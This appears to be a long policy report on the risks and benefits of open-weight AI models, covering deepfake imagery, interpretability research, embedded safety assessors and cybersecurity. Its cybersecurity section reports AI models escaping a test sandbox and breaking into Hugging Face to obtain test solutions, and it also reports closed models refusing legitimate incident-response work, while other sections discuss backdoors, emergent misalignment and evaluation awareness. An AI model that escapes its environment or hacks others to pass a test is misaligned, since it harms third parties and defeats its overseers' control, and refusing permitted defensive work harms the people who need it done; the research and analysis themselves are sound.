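People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexualised images of real people, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models had added considerably to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, others need no skill to use it. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone. A company with a closed model can at least block such requests.

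Child abuse images harm victims, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated ones could also overwhelm investigators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal.

Non-consensual intimate images made with open models are hard to prevent because people already have the models. Websites can remove model versions made for this purpose, and social networks can take down the images, using a service called StopNCII to help coordinate removals. These measures work less well on anonymous sites and encrypted channels, and better safeguards in future models would not change the models people already have.

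For that reason, the marginal risk of the next open image model may be small, even though the total harm is large. Someone who wants to make these images can already use a model from 2022. A developer could publish another model of the same quality, correctly find that it adds almost no risk, and still contribute to a practice that has hurt many people.

### When small additions become large

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that small increases can add up. OpenAI's researchers recognised this when they tested gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues give the same warning. The harm from several releases can also far exceed the sum of their marginal risks. If two developers publish equally capable models on the same day, each like the stronger one in the table above, either can truthfully say that attackers would have had an equal model without its release. Each release's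 marginal risk is therefore close to zero, yet together they cause $25 million of harm.

Supporters of open release reply that one developer's restraint changes little. If Moonshot had withheld K3, attackers might have waited a month for GLM-5.3, while researchers and ordinary users would have gone without a useful model for that month. This argument is strongest for developers whose models trail the best open ones. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. If OpenAI published a model at Ergo's level, attackers with enough hardware would gain almost nothing in general ability. They would gain more from a model at the closed frontier, because no open developer could supply an equal one yet.

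The reply also assumes that the other developers will go ahead. If each of them reasons this way, they all publish and the assumption comes true. Only a few companies make open models near the frontier, so an agreement among them, or a rule covering all of them, could delay access much longer than any one company could alone. A government should therefore consider the combined effect of the releases it could influence, even if a single company reasonably considers only its own.

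Some developers have shown restraint without such a rule. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write that account, so it isn't independent. Still, the short delay didn't stop GLM-5.3, a leading model, from competing with K3.

Tse and colleagues propose testing open models more strictly the closer they come to the best closed models. An open model that surpassed the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one level with them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a lighter check. This would save effort on models that add little risk. But closed models keep improving, so a model that would get thorough testing today might get only a light check next year, although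 it would be just as useful to an attacker. The lighter check would make sense only if defenders had used the year to prepare.

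## What safety researchers can do with open weights and cannot do without them

The most concrete safety argument for publishing weights is that researchers who have them can read and alter a model's internal activity, retrain it, and give other people an identical copy to check. Most of this research uses models from companies such as Alibaba and Google.

### Reading a model's internal activity

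A model may answer safely because its training made it safe in general, or because something in the prompt resembled a safety test. The answer can look the same in both cases, so researchers try to find out what happened inside the model.

Many of these researchers study neurons. For each token, a neuron calculates a single number, called its activation. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the list that represents the token. A strong activation, positive or negative, therefore affects later layers a good deal, while one near zero has almost no effect. To work out what a neuron does, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common.

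For years this seemed unpromising because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers often train a second model to separate the concepts before studying them.

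In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was mostly a misreading. He works at Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internals. From preliminary checks of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He warned that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

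Cammarata and four colleagues then tested the idea more formally on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, most random passages obviously won't make it fire.

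In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A vague description would probably fail this test, because the predictions have to be about the right size and on the right tokens.

Other researchers had been sceptical of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to a Newsroom America report (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The November measurements partly address Potts's objection but do less to address Hilton's, because a good description of each neuron doesn't explain how large numbers of neurons together produce a plan or a lie.

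### Changing the activity to find causes

A neuron that fires whenever a model behaves a certain way may not help cause that behavior. Researchers can check by changing the neuron's activity and running the model again.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero for each token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons therefore contribute little to any one prediction, so researchers looking for its cause have fewer neurons to check. But the 2.9% is an average over text, and a rare dangerous behaviour could still depend on activations that hardly affect the average.

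A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies small sets of neurons that encode the middle step in questions like this one. Altering those neurons' activity changed the model's answer. In a separate test of matching verbs to their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's output.

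The method used in these two tasks is relevant to safety, even though the tasks themselves mostly aren't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of ordinary testing. With the weights, a researcher could look for the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, suppress it and see whether the model still behaves well. Through an API, the researcher can only try to write a more convincing test.

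### Training models to misbehave

Researchers also make models misbehave on purpose, because a fault is easier to study when they know what caused it. One such fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers reported this in 2025 in several models, including GPT-4o, which they retrained through OpenAI's API. Outsiders could discover the effect without the weights, but they need the weights to see what changed inside the model.

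Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the retrained models had emergent misalignment. Others had backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour and showed that retraining had largely reused functions the neurons already had.

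They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who tested these models only by asking questions would have seen low scores and might have thought the knowledge was gone. The finding is a direct safety benefit of open weights, because a developer who relied on one of those methods would have overestimated its model's safety.

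The approach has limits. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than software trained on labelled examples. The researchers also knew the model had a fault, because someone had put it there. A fault that develops during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model or look less distinctive.

An attacker could use the same tools to find which parts of a model produce its refusals. That probably adds little danger, since attackers can already remove refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

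### Repeating someone else's experiment

Goodfire published its neuron measurements on 10 November 2026. Within eighteen days, a pseudonymous author had applied a version of one of Goodfire's tests to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

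The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed 21.5% of its neurons, nearly three times the share Goodfire had reported for the one model it tested. The difference may be partly because Goodfire's model, like gpt-oss, uses only a few blocks of its weights for each token, which excludes most of its neurons before the test begins. Still, the new results make it harder to generalise from Goodfire's figure, and the author didn't need anyone's permission to produce them.

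A closed model can change or disappear before anyone repeats an experiment on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and outsiders can no longer run it. That version would be useful to study because the fault arose unintentionally in a real product. OpenAI was right to withdraw it from ChatGPT, but doing so left only its own staff able to investigate what had gone wrong inside the model.

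### Whether the findings carry over to stronger models

Safety researchers worry most about the strongest closed models but usually experiment on much smaller open ones, which can mislead them. In Gemma 3, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have badly misjudged the largest. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), so the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. A researcher would still need to know GPT-6 Astra's size and design to extend the trend to it.

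Large open models reduce this problem. Cammarata reported similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, which was close to the best closed models when it came out. He left the details for a later paper. However, few university groups have the hardware to check his results.

Some evidence also suggests that simple mechanisms recur in different models. Arora and colleagues took their question about cities and capitals from an earlier Anthropic study, which found a similar middle step in one of the company's closed models. This evidence covers only one easy task, and a model's tendency to deceive may depend much more on how its developer trained it than a simple mechanism like this does.

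After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, Apollo Research argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Publishing the finished model's weights would not have helped either, because investigators would have needed the intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, and records of what the models did during training.

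Methods generally seem to carry over between models better than findings do. If researchers develop a technique on Qwen, OpenAI could try it on its own models the next day. But a claim that most neurons serve one function, or that a certain kind of training causes deception, has to be checked again on each new model. With closed models, only the developer and its chosen partners can do that.

### Opening retired models for research

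Publishing models that companies no longer sell, as Weil once suggested, would let outsiders do some of that checking. The weights of GPT-4o would probably add little to what attackers can do, because open models overtook it long ago. Researchers could use the weights to study how OpenAI's training affected a model, which they cannot do with Qwen. They could also connect what they found inside the model to problems users had reported, such as flattery.

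Opening a series of retired models would be more valuable than opening one, because researchers could look for a warning sign in an older model and then check whether it predicted how the next one behaved. This would directly test whether findings carry over from one model to the next, at least within one company's models.

But retired models would probably not provide most of the benefit of open weights. For many experiments, researchers already have open models more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also poorly suited to studying long, unsupervised hacking tasks, because it can hardly do them. Releasing its weights would help researchers explain past faults more than prepare for new ones.

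The supply of suitable models would also run out. OpenAI began treating models as High capability in biology in July 2025, so a policy of publishing every model two years after launch would start to conflict with its current rules in mid-2027.

OpenAI could instead let vetted researchers examine the internals of retired models on secure computers. This would preserve much of the research value at less risk, but people without OpenAI's approval could not check the results.

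### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI is now trying a version of this with its current models. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work, and the evaluators have published some of the terms.

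| Assessor | What it will study | What it gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals about problems in training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
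| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |

This access is in some ways much better than having the weights, because a downloaded model comes without its training records, its earlier checkpoints or the people who built it. The assessors can also study models OpenAI has not released, while it can still fix them. Goodfire's project shows that outsiders can even examine a model's internals without anyone publishing the weights.

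The assessors have limited time and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. It isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access, but it may report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

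The limits on publication matter more for science. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them, but other researchers will not.

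Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Goodfire is also free to publish what it learns, but its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

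A recent assessment at Anthropic shows how much such terms can remove. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable and may even be good for safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine most of what it was based on.

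These arrangements are still more open than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had API access to the model and could see its unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The new assessors can at least tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators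 notice what they have missed. An employee with a concern might well keep quiet if the company had to know about the conversation first.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside teams investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly backing away from it. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows from the inside how such investigations work. Transluce similarly describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

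OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Even full employee-level access would not replace open weights. Inside access is better for finding out whether a particular company's new model is safe, because the assessors can answer questions about OpenAI's strongest models that nobody can answer by studying Qwen. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed on what they would study, and a pseudonymous critic would have little chance of being let in to repeat their work. Open weights are better for developing methods and letting strangers challenge the results.

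### gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model for safety work

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard specifically for safety. The two models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, are tools for moderating content and have the same licence as gpt-oss. Their main users are likely to be websites and app developers.

The user gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and some content to check, such as a message, an AI model's answer or a whole conversation. The model works through the policy in writing, then returns a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum can write its own definition of cheating and change it the same day.

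Most moderation software learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It is not given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining the software. For its own products, OpenAI had already built a tool called Safety Reasoner that takes the policy as input, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of that approach.

In OpenAI's hardest test, the model had to apply several policies to the same text, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right about every one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

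| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These scores understate how accurately the models judge a single policy. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy for a single policy. The comparison between models is more informative. The extra training added 11 to 14 points and brought two fairly small models slightly above GPT-5.

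The advantage was smaller on two public sets of examples. OpenAI measured performance on these with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most harmful content and raises few false alarms. The larger safeguard model scored 82.9% on one set and 79.3% on the other, about two and a half points above gpt-oss-120b on each. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the safeguard model on the second set.

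An outside test, *BELLS-O* (2026), measured how often moderation models recognised harmful exchanges with an AI model, using 100 exchanges in each of 11 categories. The smaller safeguard model caught between 71.2% and 98.6%, depending on the category. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it caught 97.4%, while gpt-oss-20b, the model it was made from, caught 66.5%. But the ordinary gpt-oss-120b caught more than the smaller safeguard model in every category, and Qwen3Guard, with only 8 billion weights, caught more in all but one when used in strict mode. These figures do not count false alarms, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

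OpenAI acknowledges that software trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model often takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large site. OpenAI addresses the second problem by using smaller, faster models to pick out what Safety Reasoner should examine. The written reasoning can also contain mistakes, including about the policy itself, so moderators shouldn't rely on it to explain a decision.

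OpenAI could have offered the same service only through an API, but publishing the weights lets a site check private messages without sending them to OpenAI. The release probably added little risk, since OpenAI used no extra biology or hacking data to train the models. But someone who wants to get harmful content past a site's filter can download the model and test wordings in private until one gets through. A site can make this harder by keeping its policy secret or retraining its copy, though an attacker can still learn a good deal from the public version.

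## Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can report it to the developer, who repairs it, or use it to break into other people's computers. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, and defenders often build a working attack too, to learn how serious a flaw is. AI models that get better at this work therefore help both groups, and both sides of the debate over open weights cite the same progress as evidence.

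AI models have quickly become better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. A year later, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a closed model that OpenAI built for security specialists, to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). Defenders can use such a model to repair the flaws, but if criminals get it first, they have hundreds of ways to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary account.

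### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through software that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

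Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. Its staff then worked out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

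The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left out the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

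The test, ExploitGym, requires models to turn 898 known flaws in real software into working attacks. The best model succeeded on only 157 in the original study, which Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI's models instead escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them.

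Later that month, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack took place on 9–13 July, and that the closed models Hugging Face had tried were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other online services.

The two companies agree on most of this. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already containing the attack, and reconstructing it with open models, when their teams first spoke. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, attributes the intrusion mainly to the research prototype. The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, and it is plausible because such a log would contain many attack commands, which could trigger safeguards that check for them.

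It is less clear how well OpenAI was monitoring its own test. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to a timeline by Willison, the company realised it was responsible for the attack only when it asked for some credentials to be revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

### Why both sides cite the incident

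Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He still drew the lesson that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender needs broad access to AI. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

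The incident does support them on one point. Hugging Face had urgent, legitimate work to do, and when closed models refused much of it, an open model, GLM-5.2, did it. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in hacking, but it was good enough for reading logs.

The incident is weaker evidence that open models stop attacks. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the investigation, and by Forlini's dates the attack had ended three days before the company announced it. Hugging Face also runs the main site for sharing open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion that they help defenders. It has hardware and expertise that most victims lack. Its own conclusion was fairly modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

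The attack also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless, because the developer can lose control of it. But because the prototype's weights were private, OpenAI could shut it down, encrypt it and bar its researchers from using it. OpenAI could also establish whose models were responsible, whereas Hugging Face couldn't identify the model from its record of thousands of the agent's actions. If a criminal had used a downloaded model for the same attack, Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was.

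### What each side gains from the weights

For a defender, the main advantages of open weights are privacy, freedom from refusals and independence from a supplier. Hugging Face ran the model on its own systems, so it never sent the stolen credentials in its log to an outside provider, and no provider could have cut off the model during the investigation.

Attackers benefit from the same features because nobody can monitor or ban someone who runs a model privately. They can also train the model on a particular kind of target and practise against a private copy of the victim's software.

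Supporters of open release argue that refusals now hurt defenders more than attackers, because a determined criminal can always use an open model that doesn't refuse. This is true only of tasks that open models can already do. Refusals and monitoring still hinder criminals on tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. As open models catch up, the argument will apply to more tasks.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a paper from February 2026, takes a position between the two sides. It argues that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders should build highly capable hacking agents before their adversaries do. But it would confine those agents to audited test networks and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend. An effective, purely defensive agent may be hard to build, since finding a flaw is most of the work of exploiting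 it. Moonshot's attempt to filter hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training removed little of the skill.

### How well open models can hack

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several open models. Some of their tests are short tasks that require one skill. Others take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. For the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, the two institutes used ExploitBench, which The Decoder describes as a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

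| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| AISI's 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average |
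| Doing Life, a small company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: finished 3 of 10 runs | Claude Mythos 5: finished 2 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | Kimi K3.1 Pro: never finished | Mythos 5: never finished |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the ExploitBench scores, and *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the results for the last two networks. With only ten runs each, the difference between three successes and two is not meaningful, and the two models performed about equally.

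The rows use different tests, so they don't show that open models went from less than half the closed score to parity between July and December. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held while both kinds of model have improved. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would make similar jumps. By November, an open model was available that matched a closed model from June.

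Earlier cyber ranges lacked many of the defences of a real network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, explains that the Doing Life range has more, including antivirus software on every machine and cryptographic signatures on network traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro still got through in three of ten runs.

AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through an API, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. An ordinary Anthropic customer would have had a harder time getting Mythos 5 to do the same work. An attacker without special access may therefore find the open model more useful, even though the two models have similar abilities.

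### What criminals have used

Public evidence of hackers using AI comes largely from hosted services. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to help spy on and break into about 30 targets. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign of about seven weeks against nine Mexican government targets as the work of a single operator, who combined two AI platforms to do what would previously have required a team.

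These cases show that hackers can get serious help from hosted models despite the safeguards, but not that they prefer hosted models to open ones. Anthropic was able to examine its own customers' activity, as OpenAI did when it caught state-linked hackers. With an open model, investigators may have to get hold of an attacker's files, which is how Gambit learned about the Mexican campaign. They will probably miss most attacks that use open models, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

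### Patching, cost and who moves first

In the long run, a model that finds software flaws should help defenders more than attackers, because each repair is permanent and protects everyone who installs it. Developers can also check their code before release, when no attacker has seen it.

A flaw remains dangerous until everyone has installed the fix. If the Linux developers could fix ten flaws a week, they would need more than a year to fix the 588 new ones, even if nobody found any others. Attackers can also study each fix to learn what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't easily update, so a flaw that a browser company would fix within days may stay open there for years.

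Attackers need only one success, so cheap attempts help them. According to Forlini, most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing, but the agent kept trying other routes. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

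Faisal puts the cost of a successful run with K3.1 Pro at about $42. If the model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. In a real network the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failed one may alert the victim. Monitoring helps the defender here, as it helped Hugging Face. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another.

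Timing may matter most. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but if a developer publishes a frontier model's weights immediately, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. Attackers can probably use it sooner, since a criminal can start that evening but a hospital has to find the hardware, get approval and test every fix before installing it.

But the preparation time is of little direct use to defenders who can't get the closed model, because they are waiting for the open version too.

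### Access for vetted defenders

The leading American companies try to give defenders that head start through programmes that vet users. Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users abilities that its public models might block, and Google's Fairwind offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its hacking safeguards. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Two months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

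OpenAI now has two levels of access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Red also covers simulated attacks. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of 2026, to a small group of approved Red customers, and it planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks.

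In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would answer requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red customers, answered 95% of them, while the version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue customers answered 2% and the public version 1.5%. Blue access therefore gives little extra help to a customer who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

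Blue access might still have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI says this access removes guardrails that interfere with tasks such as incident response, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the August figures don't cover tasks like reading a log. But OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted programme only after the attack. Vetting may take too long for a company that applies only once it needs help.

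Vetted access has one large advantage over open release. OpenAI can monitor approved customers and cut them off, and it trains GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Vetted access can also benefit people who never use the model. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, Shao reports. Once Mozilla repairs them, everyone who updates Firefox will be safer. For widely used software like this, giving a few hundred well-chosen users access may provide much of the protection that a public release would, without giving criminals the model.

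Outside researchers are less help with software that only one company uses. They are unlikely to check a small hospital's booking system or investigate a break-in there. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described a vision of "democratizing AI-powered defense", but the updated model released in June went to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. Independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them, and small organisations without security staff, are likely to get the strongest models last.

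In September, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. This could help a water company that can't afford the tools or doesn't know how to use them. It does less for an organisation that can't send its data to OpenAI, or for a government that doesn't want its defences to depend on an American company's approval. Their realistic option is still an open model that is some months behind the best closed ones.

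## Concentration of power and loss of control

Programmes like OpenAI's Daybreak let a few American companies decide who may use the strongest AI. Many supporters of open models fear that whoever controls the technology could dominate everyone who depends on it. Opponents worry more that capable models will spread to people nobody can monitor, or will act on their own when nobody can stop them. Both fears grew in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Within two weeks, the heads of several AI companies published rival plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) called "competing theories of danger".

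### The July letter

The industry letter that OpenAI signed, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on Microsoft's website on 24 July. Most of it is about the economy. The signatories argue that open weights give small companies and universities cheaper access to AI, increase competition, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They ask the US government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

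In their safety argument, they concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They say closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a society relying on only a few of them has single points of failure. They argue that open models let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

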